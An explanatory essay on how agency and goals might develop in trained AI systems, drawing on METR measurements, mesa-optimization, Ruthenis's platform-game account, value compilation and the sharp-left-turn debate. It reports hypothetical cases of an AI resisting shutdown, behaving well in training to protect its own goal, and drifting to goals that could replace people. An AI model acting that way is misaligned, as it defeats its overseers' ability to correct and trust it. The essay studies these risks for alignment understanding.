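# How agency could develop step by step in AI systems

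## What it means for an AI system to become an agent

An AI agent is a system that works on a task by acting, observing the results, and choosing further actions accordingly. A language model that writes a program, runs it, reads the error messages and corrects the code is an agent in this sense, while a program that only labels photographs is not. Engineers create such a model by setting up a very large collection of adjustable numbers and a procedure that changes them in small steps to improve a score, without writing the rules by which the model decides what to do next. How that procedure can produce a system that plans and pursues goals is disputed, and the competing explanations lead to different expectations about what the goals will be.

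These systems can already do a good deal. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, times human experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs AI agents on the same tasks. It then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the time the experts needed. The task length at which the curve passes 50% is the agent's "50% time horizon". In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR added much longer tasks in a November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The horizon measures how hard a task is for people and is a poor guide to how long a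 model can work unattended.

Part of such an agent is ordinary software. METR places each model in a scaffold, a program that gives it tools and manages its exchange with the computer. The other part is a trained network, and the puzzle is why, when run in the scaffold, it picks actions that together complete a task.

### How training shapes a network

A neural network turns inputs into outputs, and its weights, the adjustable numbers, determine how. Training scores the outputs with a loss, a number that falls as the outputs improve. It calculates how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, and then moves all the weights a short distance in the direction that lowers it. This is gradient descent:

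θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

Here θ stands for the weights, L for the loss, ∇L for its slope with respect to each weight, and η for the small step size. Training repeats this step a vast number of times. The formula contains no term for plans or goals. Each step depends on the slope at the network's current weights, so a complicated mechanism generally has to develop through stages that each lower the loss a little, or at least don't raise it.

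Developers usually train a language model in two phases. In the first, pretraining, the model predicts the next word, or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that came next, so a probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of one in a hundred gives a loss of 4.6. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, point out that this learning uses generic algorithms and no hand-written rules, yet a layered network can store higher-order patterns that work somewhat like categories and regularities.

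In reinforcement learning, the model tries things and receives a reward, and training makes the choices that led to high reward more likely. Training usually aims to maximize the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where each r is the reward at one step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) attributes recent gains in coding and mathematics to this method, because a computer can check solutions in those fields. The method is harder to apply to work such as choosing a research direction, where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. The reward or loss that training uses to score a system is called its outer objective.

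A platform game, in which a character runs and jumps between ledges, can illustrate the remaining terms. Suppose a network controls the character and is rewarded in training for picking up a coin. The network's policy is its whole mapping from what is on the screen to which button it presses. "Jump when a projectile comes close" is a heuristic, a rule that links a kind of situation to an action without working out the consequences. A world model is an internal representation that lets the network predict how its surroundings will change, for instance that a jump from this ledge ends on spikes and a jump from the next one ends on solid ground. The network plans if it represents both jumps, evaluates their predicted consequences and acts on the comparison. A planning loop is a repeated cycle of proposing, testing and revising courses of action.

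Training does not have to produce agency in a single step. A game character that jumps to avoid projectiles will survive more often if it times its jumps by predicting where the projectile is about to be, and that prediction is already a small part of a world model. Comparing the predicted landings of two jumps helps a little more. Agency could therefore develop gradually, but these examples do not show that training works this way, and on a simple enough level good reflexes would be sufficient.

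### Goals, habits and degrees of agency

The coin may be the character's goal, or merely the place where its habits tend to end up. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) describe two properties of goals, though not as a strict definition. A goal steers behaviour towards what would achieve it, and it combines with other goals and with new knowledge. Psychologists use the second property to test for goals. They teach a rat to find water in a maze and then move the water. If the rat needs very little retraining to stop going to the old spot, they take this as evidence of a goal. A rat that keeps going there is following a habit. Moving the coin would test the game character in the same way.

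Abel and Ho also show why blending habits can't replace having a goal. A rat might know one good route to a big cheese by way of a small blue cheese, and another by way of a small pink one. If it averages the two routes, it may go down the middle and miss both small cheeses. A rat that first combines the goals and then works out a route collects all three. Planning helps in cases like this, where old reactions fit the parts of a situation but not the whole.

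Agency comes in degrees. Chai and Railton describe it as the capacity to act on the world and on or with other agents, and break it into seven capacities: representing the environment and the available behaviours, having goals, attaching expected values to behaviours, deciding between them, planning and self-monitoring, learning from surprises, and doing all this without outside control. A motion-sensitive light switch has almost no agency. A sponge larva cannot plan, but it swims towards light, avoids threats and finds a place to settle on a reef. A robot vacuum cleaner that learns a map of the room has a similarly modest degree of agency. Today's AI agents have much more, although Chai and Railton note that people still supply most of their end goals.

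### Behaviour, planning and a single goal

Arguments about AI agency often merge three questions: whether a system behaves as if it had goals, whether it plans internally, and whether it has one stable goal. The answers can differ for the same system. A thermostat behaves as if it wanted the room at 20 degrees, and its target stays fixed until someone changes it, but it doesn't consider different courses of action. A conventional chess program plans by searching through sequences of moves, and it has a single objective that its programmers wrote. A person plans a holiday but brushes their teeth by habit. They may want both to save money and to travel, and ten years later they may want neither. People are far more capable agents than thermostats, even though their goals are less unified and less stable.

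An observer can study whether a system behaves as if it had goals without examining its internals, but Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure this objectively. They examine a definition by MacDermott and colleagues, on which a system is directed at a goal to the extent that the hypothesis "it is optimizing for this" predicts its decisions well. A mouse that wanders at random through a maze gets the lowest score for seeking cheese, and one that always takes the single best turn gets the highest. But if every path leads to the same result, random wandering and perfect pursuit look identical. Even when the mouse heads for the cheese, its path does not reveal whether it wants this cheese, any cheese or an end to hunger. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system.

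The examples do not fully support that conclusion. They show that behaviour in one setting is not enough to distinguish between similar goals, but an experimenter can change the setting, swap the cheese and see what the mouse does. A mouse may also want cheese very much but lack the skill to get it, so Everitt and colleagues first measure what a system can do and then ask how fully it uses those abilities on the task. Because an agent can also act on false beliefs, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) compares the agent's behaviour with its internal beliefs as well as with the true state of its surroundings.

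Whether a system plans depends on its internal computation. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective explicitly represented within it. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. Similarly, training optimizes an image classifier for accuracy, but the classifier generally does not optimize for anything itself. If training produces a network that runs its own search, the network is a mesa-optimizer (from the Greek for "below", as "meta" is for "above"), and the objective of that search is its mesa-objective. The term refers to the whole network, not to a smaller agent inside it. A network that plans towards an explicitly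 represented goal is one kind of mesa-optimizer.

The definition is clear for a chess program but less clear for a trained network, whose weights are not labeled. What counts as an explicit objective in a human brain is not obvious either. Researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier that reads specific information from a network's activations, but they need to know what to look for. Xu and Rivera, for instance, trained classifiers to distinguish networks that had learned from sparse scoring from those that had learned from dense scoring, and treated the sparse-scoring networks as the goal-directed ones. Rajcic and Søgaard object that examining a network's internals still doesn't settle which of two closely related goals it has.

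A network that clearly plans may still pursue a goal other than the one training rewarded. Hubinger and colleagues describe a maze-running agent that earns reward for reaching doors, all of which happen to be red. Throughout training, the goals "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn identical scores. In a new maze with blue doors and other red objects, the agent might navigate expertly to the red objects. Competently pursuing an unintended goal in new situations is called goal misgeneralization. Human evolution is a loose parallel, which they present only as an analogy. Natural selection favoured the spread of genes, but it produced people who plan for many other things and sometimes decide not to have children.

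A system that plans may not have a single goal. Hubinger and colleagues assume that internal search gives a system enough structure to expect coherent objectives, but say in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for that. A network could plan to reach the coin on one level and to stay safe on the next. Goals can also be more or less stable. *Defining AI Agents*, a 2026 compendium of criteria and tests, includes a scale on which purely reactive behaviour scores 0, a system that can restate a goal but is easily redirected scores 1, one that holds its goal within a single context scores 2, and one that holds it through distractions scores 3.

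### Kokotajlo's six levels

In 2022 Daniel Kokotajlo, a writer on AI forecasting, drew on an idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett to arrange the algorithms that can control behaviour in a loose hierarchy. Algorithms at higher levels need more computation and can handle a wider range of situations.

1. Do what worked for your ancestors. A creature swims towards warmth because it inherited that reaction.
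2. Do what worked for you. An animal reacts at random to begin with, and learns to run from red things after red things have hurt it.
3. Do what worked for others like you. A new player watches a better one clear a gap and copies the run-up.
4. Do what worked in your head. A player imagines two routes across the level and takes the one that ends better.
5. Learn from experience how to think. Someone works out how to brush their teeth the first few times, and later leaves it to a routine and saves the planning for something else.
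6. Learn ways of thinking from imitation and imagination. Someone reads about expected utility, which weighs outcomes by their probability, starts to use it, then imagines cases where it goes wrong and amends it.

Real minds move between levels, and readers disagreed about where to place them. One reader placed most people at the fourth or fifth level and thought that GPT-3, a 2020 language model, reached the fourth with the right prompting. Kokotajlo placed people at the sixth, though he granted that most of their thinking happens at lower levels. He also accepted that the sixth level should be split, because learning a way of thinking from imagined experience is much harder than copying one.

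A trained network with fixed weights and nothing but heuristics belongs on the lowest rung of the ladder, however well it plays, because its learning happened during training, much as the swimming creature's happened during evolution. To reach a higher rung, it has to do some of the learning while running, for example through in-context learning, which means adapting to new information without changing its weights.

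In a sequel, *Why agents are powerful* (2022), Kokotajlo considered defining agents as systems at the fourth level and above, though he preferred a broader view centred on feedback loops that gather resources such as data and money. A system at the third level can look much like an agent without planning, by imitating successful agents, but it tends to fall behind when it has no good examples to imitate. Kokotajlo conjectured that selecting for fast learning and high scores across many environments will move systems up the levels until they are agents. He acknowledged that he had nothing close to a proof or a decisive empirical study.

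The ladder orders algorithms by power, but it does not explain how training gets from one to the next. A higher algorithm might be better in every way and still be unreachable through small steps that each have to improve performance. The ladder also does not specify what a planner at the fourth level plans for.

### Four accounts of how agency develops

Four accounts are meant to fill these gaps. In the first, a planner develops out of heuristics, proves more useful than they are and gradually takes control. Thane Ruthenis, who holds this view, adds in *Value Formation* that training will not simply make the planner pursue the outer objective, since that would bypass the heuristics and lose the knowledge stored in them. Shard theory has a similar starting point, but in it many context-dependent values keep control and use planning as a tool. In the third account, language models pick up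 agency from the human behaviour recorded in the text they learn to predict. The fourth is based on reinforcement learning and concerns which motives would lead a system to act in ways that earn reward.

More than one of these accounts can be partly true. For example, a model might learn to plan by copying people, and reward might then reshape its motives. The main disagreements are over whether planning ends up controlling the heuristics and values it developed alongside, whether many goals merge into one, and how much we can infer from the outer objective about what a trained system will pursue when its situation changes.

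## How a planner could grow out of simple learned reactions

A few fixed rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so a network that learns the game does not need to search through possible moves. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues gave human survival on the savanna as an example of a task where searching did seem to help. They tried to work out how the two cases differ, and so when training would produce a mesa-optimizer, a learned system that itself runs a search. Their answer depends on where the work of finding good actions can be done most efficiently.

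The work of selecting a policy can be measured in bits. Each bit halves the set of options, so ten bits narrow 1,024 candidate policies down to one. Training can do this work in advance by tuning reactions that the network later applies without any search, or the network can do it while running by searching for an action that fits the situation. Tuned reactions are more efficient when there are few situations to cover. Search is more useful when new situations are common, as in chess, where players constantly reach positions that nobody has seen before. The best chess, Go and shogi programs of 2019 combined learned heuristics with a hand-written tree search.

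A toy model makes the trade-off explicit. Suppose the environment comes in N versions, each of which needs a completely different policy, and training has P bits to spend. Teaching the network to do x bits of its own searching costs f(x) of them. The rest goes into tuning, and the N versions have to share it. The best amount of search is the x that maximizes the total for each version:

x* = argmax over x of [ (P − f(x)) / N + x ]

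The last x is not divided by N, because the network can direct its whole search at whichever version it is in. Suppose P is 1,000 bits, and learning a search procedure that contributes 10 bits uses 400 of them. With ten versions, tuning alone gives each version 100 bits, while tuning plus search gives 70. With a hundred versions, tuning alone gives 10 bits and tuning plus search gives 16. The two are equal at 40 versions.

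Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that their model makes questionable simplifications. Its most doubtful assumption is that the versions have nothing in common. In a platform game, a good reaction to spikes helps on every level that has them, and when reactions carry over like this, training does not have to divide its tuning N ways. The pull towards search then depends on how many situations need their own solution, which may be far fewer than the total.

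The other main argument in *Risks from Learned Optimization* is that training tends to favour simplicity. A general procedure for getting through mazes takes much less information to store than a list of every turn in a long maze, so with enough pressure towards simplicity, a network might learn to solve all mazes after training on only one. A limit on running time has the opposite effect, because search is slower than stored reactions. Mesa-optimizers are more likely in large networks, which can represent more algorithms, and in networks with a memory, which can spread a long search over several steps. They are less likely when each system's tasks are narrow, or when a search procedure is built in by hand, since a learned search would then add less. Tasks that involve predicting people may encourage mesa-optimizers, because a network that models how people optimize could reuse the same machinery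 for its own reasoning.

All this concerns what training would favour if it could reach it. Half a search procedure may be useless, and gradient descent needs a path of small improvements. Hubinger and colleagues call this condition reachability, but they do not describe such a path.

### Eight steps in a platform game

*Towards Gears-Level Understanding of Agency* (Thane Ruthenis, 2022) describes how a planner could grow out of simple learned reactions. Ruthenis calls his account highly speculative and offers it as an aid to intuition. He expects the details to be wrong, since nobody has observed such a process. In his example, a network learns to play platform games by reward, and at each step it meets something that its existing abilities handle badly.

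The network begins as a set of fixed reactions, such as jumping when a projectile approaches and moving right when the exit is to the right. Reward strengthens the reactions that work, and these are enough as long as every level has the same rules. In an earlier post, *Agency As a Natural Abstraction*, Ruthenis discusses a real network trained on CoinRun, a platform game. Researchers found understandable features in it for enemies, saws and coins, but only at the level of detail that the game randomized. The game's rules never changed, and Ruthenis infers that the network handled them with a tangle of game-specific tricks.

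If jump height varies from level to level, reactions timed for one height fail at another, so the network does better if it tests the jump at the start and adjusts all its movement reactions to match. Ruthenis calls this trivial meta-learning because the kind of adjustment is already known. Jump height is a single number, and training can install a ready-made correction for each value. The network can then handle varying settings, provided it can carry information from one moment to the next.

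In the third step the rules start to combine. On some levels the jump button also fires a shot, and the levels contain vases that the player shouldn't break, enemies it has to kill and ceilings with spikes. Jumping near a vase can now break it, and attacking an enemy from under the spikes can send the player into them. The network can't learn either adjustment by adding its rules for jumping to its rules for shooting. If n rules can each be on or off, there are 2^n combinations. Twenty rules give 1,048,576, too many to memorize an adjustment for each, so the network has to find adjustments itself by trying something, checking the result and changing its reactions. To tell an improvement from a mistake, it needs a measure of success, called its mesa-objective, which Ruthenis expects to be something that went along with high reward in training. He calls the network at this stage a baby optimizer,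 because it experiments but doesn't plan.

The number of combinations somewhat overstates the pressure to do more than memorize. If the rules did not interact, twenty adjustments would cover all million combinations. If they interacted only in pairs, the network would need at most 190 more, one for each pair. Memorizing stops working when the right response depends on many rules at once. Whether it does depends on the game and can't be determined by counting combinations.

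Experiments are also risky, since a character that learns about spikes by touching them may die. It is safer to try things out internally first. The network has already learned when to jump, when to shoot and when to do neither. It can therefore work out most of the policy for a jump that also shoots, as long as it represents spikes and vases and how they respond to each action. This representation is a rudimentary world model, which describes platform levels in general rather than the current level, and the network uses it to rehearse. Its weights stay fixed during rehearsal, so it has to pass a summary of what it worked out to its own later steps. Its first attempt at something new is then already a sensible one.

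Objects can also combine, as when an enemy hides in a vase or a boss wears poisoned spikes. Storing every compound would take too much memory. In the fifth step, the network therefore develops a stock of basic concepts that it can combine as needed, and a procedure that keeps a short summary of each compound and drops the internal detail. People do something similar when they use the cosine function without going back to its definition. The network can now model things it has never seen by combining concepts it already has. Ruthenis calls the basic concepts mental primitives, and thinks the network's goal is probably one of them.

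That causes trouble in the sixth step. A goal that refers to a golden coin made of pixels has no clear meaning in an environment without such coins. The network has to restate the goal in concepts that fit its new surroundings, and to save memory it may keep only the restatement. It can then pursue a goal in places where the original concept doesn't apply, but if the restatement loses something important or carries over something irrelevant, the goal changes. The pressure toward this step is harder to identify than in the other steps, because a game can reward restating the goal well for a new kind of level but not for the world outside the game.

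As levels grow more chaotic, general knowledge of platform games is no longer enough, because a slightly different jump can decide whether the character lives. It becomes worthwhile for the network to model the particular ledge, gap and enemy in front of it. It can then plan in a loop, using the predicted failure of one sequence of actions to find a better one. This lets it work out a solution to the level it is on, where before it could only improve its general reactions to levels of a certain kind.

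By the eighth step the network contains both reactions and a planner, which would often lead to different actions. At first the reactions usually determine what the network does, because they have more influence on the output and the planner can barely change them. Training then shifts influence towards whichever is more useful. Ruthenis expects this to continue until the planner controls the network and can rewrite its reactions in one area after another.

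None of the steps needs a fundamentally new ingredient. Ruthenis thinks of agency as a collection of heuristics for producing heuristics, including ones for combining concepts and running a world model. This helps solve the reachability problem, because each piece is useful before the others exist. But he doesn't estimate how useful, and at any stage a few more ordinary reactions might earn the same reward with less machinery.

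### From mastering any environment to having a goal

Ruthenis is more confident about an argument that underlies the story. Fixed reactions can cover a limited domain, but no set of them covers every environment. A system that can enter any unfamiliar environment, work out its rules and do well there must therefore be able to produce suitable reactions itself. This repeats the work that training did, which makes the system an optimizer. An optimizer needs a metric to tell better from worse. Ruthenis identifies this metric with a utility function, which ranks outcomes by how strongly the system favours them, and concludes that the system is a utility maximizer.

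He also argues that capable systems will need this kind of range. Modelling human society particle by particle would take a computer larger than the Earth, so a practical system has to model objects such as people, governments or stars instead. Each kind of object follows different rules, which makes understanding the world rather like learning an endless series of games. In *Agency As a Natural Abstraction* he compares a network that plays a thousand games with a group made up of a thousand specialists and a manager that picks one for each game. The specialists have in common that each wins under the rules of its own game, so a compressed version of the whole group would take in a set of rules and look for winning actions. It could probably handle a new game too, which the specialists could not.

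The argument up to the metric is reasonable, although it fully applies only to a system that can master any environment, and a useful system may fall well short of that. But having a metric doesn't imply having a utility function. A metric can be local, such as whether a move reaches the next ledge without touching the spikes. It can be temporary, if the network drops it when the level ends. It can also come from the task, as when a driver enters a destination in a navigation program, which looks for the best route but has no preference among destinations. To help predict a system's behaviour, a utility function would have to rank outcomes across all the system's situations and stay much the same from one to the next. In a weaker sense, even the bottle cap has a utility function, since it perfectly achieves the objective of behaving like a bottle cap, as Hubinger and colleagues remark.

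Ruthenis has conceded part of this. When a reader asked why the kind of optimizer he describes would choose actions by their consequences in the real world, he replied that a mathematics engine would not necessarily see the real world as the place to achieve its goals, but that it would be extremely dangerous if it did. In *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take on Alignment* (2023), he writes that general intelligence does not require a fixed goal, since it can work towards any goal, but that each use of it needs some goal as an input. This is compatible with a very capable planner that pursues whatever its latest instructions specify.

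Such a planner could still be hard to divert from its task. *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* uses "wanting" to mean that a system keeps steering back to its target when it meets obstacles, without claiming anything about its internal states. This kind of wanting might end when the task does, so lasting goals need a separate argument. The one philosophers usually give is that inconsistent choices leave a system worse off. Rohin Shah, among others, denies that this is a reason to expect advanced AI to be goal-directed, and Grace (2021) argues against him in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*.

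### How planning could gain control

Planning can displace learned reactions even if it does worse in some situations. Suppose that in familiar situations the reactions succeed 95% of the time and planning, which is slower and sometimes mistaken, succeeds 90% of the time. In unfamiliar situations, the reactions succeed 20% of the time and planning 70%. A network that can use only one of them succeeds more often with reactions if fewer than one in eleven situations is unfamiliar, and with planning if more are.

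Ruthenis's feedback loop arises because planning can itself raise this share. While looking for more reward, the planner takes the character up to a high ledge that no reaction would have led it to. The reactions are little use there, so planning earns the reward and training gives it more influence. The character then visits more such places. Ruthenis sees a parallel in human history, in which planning produced technologies and societies that instinct had not prepared anyone for.

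For this to work, a system's choices must affect what it learns from. This happens in reinforcement learning, where the network trains on the results of its own actions. The loop cannot start in pretraining, because the text stays the same whatever the model predicts. The unfamiliar places must also offer more reward than the familiar ones, and the world model must be accurate in them even though it has been corrected least there. The advantage of planning can shrink again as these places become familiar. If the character returns to the ledge often enough, training can turn a successful plan into a new reaction, much as people turn deliberate effort into habit.

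*Convergence Towards World-Models*, a follow-up by Ruthenis, gives another reason for doubt. He supposes that heuristics gain weight when they are credited for reward. A heuristic that controls a good stand-in for the reward can get most of the credit before the network learns what the reward really depends on. A better heuristic that develops later adds little, so it never displaces the old one. Ruthenis uses this to explain why systems may end up pursuing stand-ins, but it also applies to planning, because training would do little to take control away from reactions that already earn nearly all of the available reward.

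The follow-up also allows for a planning loop that works in only one area, such as chess, and for one that many heuristics share as a tool. A shared loop could be involved in almost every decision and still serve the heuristics' various aims rather than a new goal, unless those aims merged.

### Gradual growth and the sharp left turn

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, expects a more abrupt change. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), he predicts that at some point an AI system will become good at fields far from its training, such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, but that the good behaviour its developers trained into it will not carry over. He calls this the sharp left turn. In his example, a fictional company trains a system in video games to let certain characters remove it from play and not to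 strip-mine in Minecraft. The training appears to succeed, but when the system's abilities become much more general, it begins to resist being shut down because that would interfere with whatever it is pursuing.

Soares bases this on an asymmetry between abilities and objectives. Many different tasks teach the same lessons about thinking accurately and usefully, so training that starts in different places tends to produce similar abilities. But those abilities can serve almost any objective, and he sees no comparable force pulling the objective towards the one the developers intended. His central example is again human evolution, which selected for reproduction but produced people who land on the moon and use condoms. His argument doesn't depend on AI systems rewriting themselves, since humans became far more capable than other animals without being able to do that.

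The two accounts are compatible, because Soares mostly describes what would be visible from outside, while the eight steps concern what happens inside. In *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take on Alignment*, Ruthenis distinguishes the moment when a general planner first forms from the later moment when the system's performance reflects it. The new planner has little computation available, and heuristics often override it, so experiments on the system would mostly reveal how the heuristics work. Performance could then rise steeply once planning dominates. He compares this to grokking, in which a network suddenly gets much better at a task after training has gradually built up the machinery for it.

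Small, steady improvements can have sudden effects. A plan with 100 steps, each with an independent 90% chance of success, works about once in 38,000 attempts. At 99% a step it works 37% of the time, and at 99.9% it works 90% of the time. A commenter on Ruthenis's post made a similar point with the series a + ar + ar² + …, whose sum is 2a when r is 0.5, 5a when r is 0.8 and 10a when r is 0.9, and grows without limit as r approaches 1.

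This counts against Ruthenis's view that general intelligence is something a system either has or lacks, because a jump in performance could occur without such a boundary. He compares the boundary to Turing-completeness, the property that lets a machine carry out any computation. Another commenter replied that ordinary computers have been Turing-complete for decades, and that combining them with planning algorithms brought no comparable jump.

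A jump in abilities also wouldn't by itself make the trained motives fail. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a 2025 review of the debate, includes one argument against expecting such a jump and one against expecting the motives to fail. Quintin Pope attributes much of the human leap in abilities to our capacity to pass on large amounts of knowledge. Language models already have this capacity, so he doesn't expect AI to repeat the leap. Beren Millidge argues that motives may generalize further than abilities, because it is usually easier to know what people want than how to achieve it. For example, someone can firmly oppose making a super-plague without knowing how to make one.

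The review is mostly pessimistic. An AI system that generates ideas, picks the good ones and builds on them will keep creating options that nobody considered when training its motives. The review calls this a self-generated distribution shift, and it is Ruthenis's feedback loop on a larger scale. Even so, the review guesses that the change will take longer than a single training run, and close human supervision could help during that time.

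The prediction is hard to test in advance. Soares writes that he would learn little from good answers to moral questions, and that he might change his mind if systems passed certain thresholds of ability without a sharp turn, but he can't say beforehand which thresholds. The growing time horizons that METR measures don't resolve the question either, because either more heuristics or a stronger planner could produce them.

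### Assumptions and milestones

Ruthenis's story depends on many conditions. The rules of the training environment must vary and combine enough that memorizing fails, and the network must be large enough and have some form of memory. Each intermediate stage must improve performance more than a simpler patch would. Training must continue after the planner appears, in situations the planner helped bring about. The planner must be worth the time it takes, have its own objective, and be able to change the heuristics faster than they can limit it. Its concepts and search procedure must keep working in environments unlike those of training, and its goal must survive being restated in a form the planner can still pursue.

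These conditions can fail separately. If the planner works well but takes its objectives from the heuristics, the first seven steps could all happen without the eighth. If the goal changes when it is restated, the result might be a capable planner whose aims shift with its surroundings.

Ruthenis summarizes this development in six milestones, though he says he can't specify precisely how to detect them. He suggests that a network that experiments on a new object while its weights are frozen may have reached the second milestone. The other tests here follow from his definitions.

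| Milestone | What would count as observing it |
|---|---|
| Adjusting in known ways | With its weights frozen, the network makes one test jump on a level with a new jump height and then times its other jumps correctly. |
| Adjusting in unknown ways by trial | The frozen network experiments with a new combination of rules and improves, although no stored correction fits that combination. |
| Rehearsal on a world model | Its first attempt at a new combination is already good, and a causal intervention on its representation of spikes or vases changes that attempt in the predicted way. |
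| Abstraction | It treats a compound such as a poisoned, spiked enemy as a single unit and uses that unit to understand larger compounds. |
| A complete set of basic concepts | It learns to model environments whose objects and rules have no counterpart in training. |
| The planning loop | Its activations represent alternative courses of action and their results in the present situation, and altering a predicted result changes which action it takes. |

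Ruthenis thinks GPT-3 had already passed the first milestone in 2020, because it could pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. The second milestone is hard to tell from the first, because an adjustment that looks new may be one the network memorized, and nobody knows how many it can store. The fifth is a claim about every possible environment, so no finite series of tests could fully establish it. The sixth may have no clear starting point, because a planner that the heuristics usually overrule has little effect on behaviour. An observer who watched only the character's moves could miss the planner until it was making most of the decisions.

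## How a planner could come to have a single goal

A planner that makes most of a network's decisions still needs a goal. In his eight steps, Ruthenis gives the network a mesa-objective but explains little about how it forms. His later post *Value Formation* proposes that the planner works out what purposes the network's learned reactions serve and combines those purposes into goals of its own.

### Heuristics, goals and search

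Ruthenis describes the environment as a graph of variables that affect one another. Some are the agent's observations, some are its actions, and some determine its reward. The agent's world model, M, is its own version of this graph. It can contain a variable for a spider even if the environment consists only of atoms.

A heuristic h takes one part of the world model, M_h, and recommends settings for some of the actions, A_h:

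h: M_h → A_h

In the platform game, a heuristic might use the distance to the nearest enemy to recommend jumping. Each heuristic also has a numerical activation strength, s_h, which depends on the situation. It helps settle conflicts between heuristics. Strengths have no common scale, so a heuristic with a range of 0 to 10 always loses to one with a range of 30 to 500.

A goal is a variable in the world model together with a target value, g = (m, m*). For example, the variable could be the distance to the exit and the target zero. General-purpose search, or GPS, takes the world model and one or more goals and returns actions:

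GPS: (M, g) → A

The search finds the actions that, according to the world model, bring the variable closest to its target. It accepts any target, and it is only as good as the world model. Ruthenis assumes that training has just produced such a search because fixed reactions no longer suffice. *What's General-Purpose Search*, an earlier post by johnswentworth (2022), discusses why training might do so.

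### Why training might not aim the planner at reward

Suppose the heuristics already earn half of the available reward. Ruthenis doubts that gradient descent would then give the search the variables that determine reward, with their best values as targets, although this seems the quickest way to earn the rest. The world model may not contain those variables, just as people in the Stone Age had no concept of a gene. Even if it does, turning them into a usable goal could take many changes to the weights, and the search would contribute nothing until they were complete, which is the reachability problem again. The system would also lose the heuristics' knowledge, none of which appears in the world model.

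Training could leave the heuristics in place and use the search only where they fail, which weakens the point about lost knowledge. Much then depends on how hard it is for the network to represent reward. If a game shows the score on the screen, the network will probably model the score early, and connecting the search to it might take few steps. A language model has usually read about rewards and training before its reinforcement learning begins.

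Ruthenis expects the search to start out as a tool of the heuristics. The heuristics already share the world model and a channel that carries their activation strengths, so training can connect the search to both fairly easily. A heuristic can then give the search a problem to solve, as pain makes a person look for a way to stop it. It can also steer the search away from certain plans, as fear does, or override the result, as when someone staggers back from a sudden threat. The search helps the network do better what it was already doing. Alex Turner, a proponent of shard theory, sees no reason why the heuristics should lose control of the search, but Ruthenis thinks they will, because the search can learn what the heuristics are for.

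### Working out what a heuristic is for

A heuristic produces a recommendation without recording the reason for it. Ruthenis expects training to favour making the search better at studying heuristics, because this would help with all of them at once, while rewriting them in a form the search can read would take many training steps for each one. The search can record when a heuristic activates and what changes if the network follows it. It can also use the world model to test the heuristic in simulated situations. Suppose it simulates enemies at various distances and finds that a heuristic activates more strongly the closer the enemy is, and stops activating once the enemy is five steps away. The search can then summarize the heuristic as a goal, with distance to the enemy as the variable and five steps as the target.

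This goal doesn't refer to reward. The heuristic exists because keeping away from enemies tended to earn reward, but it operates only on enemies and distances. Similarly, good chess moves are the same whether someone plays for money or for pride, so an observer could infer from the moves only that the player aims to win. Ruthenis is less sure about heuristics such as one for folding a blanket, which looks more like a skill than a value, but he decides to count it as a weak value.

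Ruthenis writes B_Σ for the combined behaviours of all the heuristics, G_Σ for the combined goals that the search infers from them, and U for the outer objective. B_Σ achieves G_Σ imperfectly, and G_Σ matches U imperfectly. A planner that pursues G_Σ directly removes the first source of error, so training gives it more computation and lets it set problems for its own later runs. But he doesn't expect this process to make the planner's goal match U exactly. Once the two agree in 95% of cases, training mostly gains more by making the planner more capable than by correcting its goal. He also expects that a planner that understood its situation would behave well in training to protect its goal.

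### Merging two goals

There may be thousands of inferred goals. Ruthenis calls merging them into fewer, more general ones "value compilation". It involves taking two goals and searching for a single variable that they control together.

Suppose the platform game has dark caves, and the search has inferred two goals: to carry 5 units of lamp oil and to carry 3 torches. With x for the oil and y for the torches, the activation strengths are

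s₁ = |x − 5| and s₂ = 2|y − 3|

The world model predicts that the brightness around the character is L = x + 2y. With the character's usual supplies, L is 5 + 6 = 11, and the search finds that the two heuristics together keep L close to 11. It infers that the heuristics' purpose is to keep the cave lit, and forms a new goal, (L, 11).

The new goal needs an activation strength too. With 3 units of oil and 2 torches, s₁ and s₂ are both 2, which adds up to 4. Brightness is 7, which is 4 below the target. The search can therefore use

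s_L = |L − 11|

In this case the merged goal is exactly as strong as the two old ones combined, and Ruthenis expects this to be approximately true in general.

Behaviour starts to change once the search drops the old targets. With 7 units of oil and 2 torches, the old goals would still have a total strength of 4, but the new one has a strength of zero because L is 11. In a fog that halves the brightness, the usual supplies would satisfy the old goals, while the new goal leads the character to collect more, perhaps 10 units of oil and 6 torches. On a sunny level, the new goal requires neither. These changes are all improvements if the old reactions earned reward only because they lit the cave, but if the oil also kept the character warm, the merger has lost something useful.

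Ruthenis gives human examples of the same process. Someone who hates the idea of murder might decide that what they really dislike is people dying, and become willing to kill a serial killer. A man who grew up loving expensive cars and silk pillows might decide that he values status, and happily exchange them for yachts and champagne. Ruthenis worries that an AI system trained to value people could come to see them as one example of something more abstract, and replace them with a better example of it.

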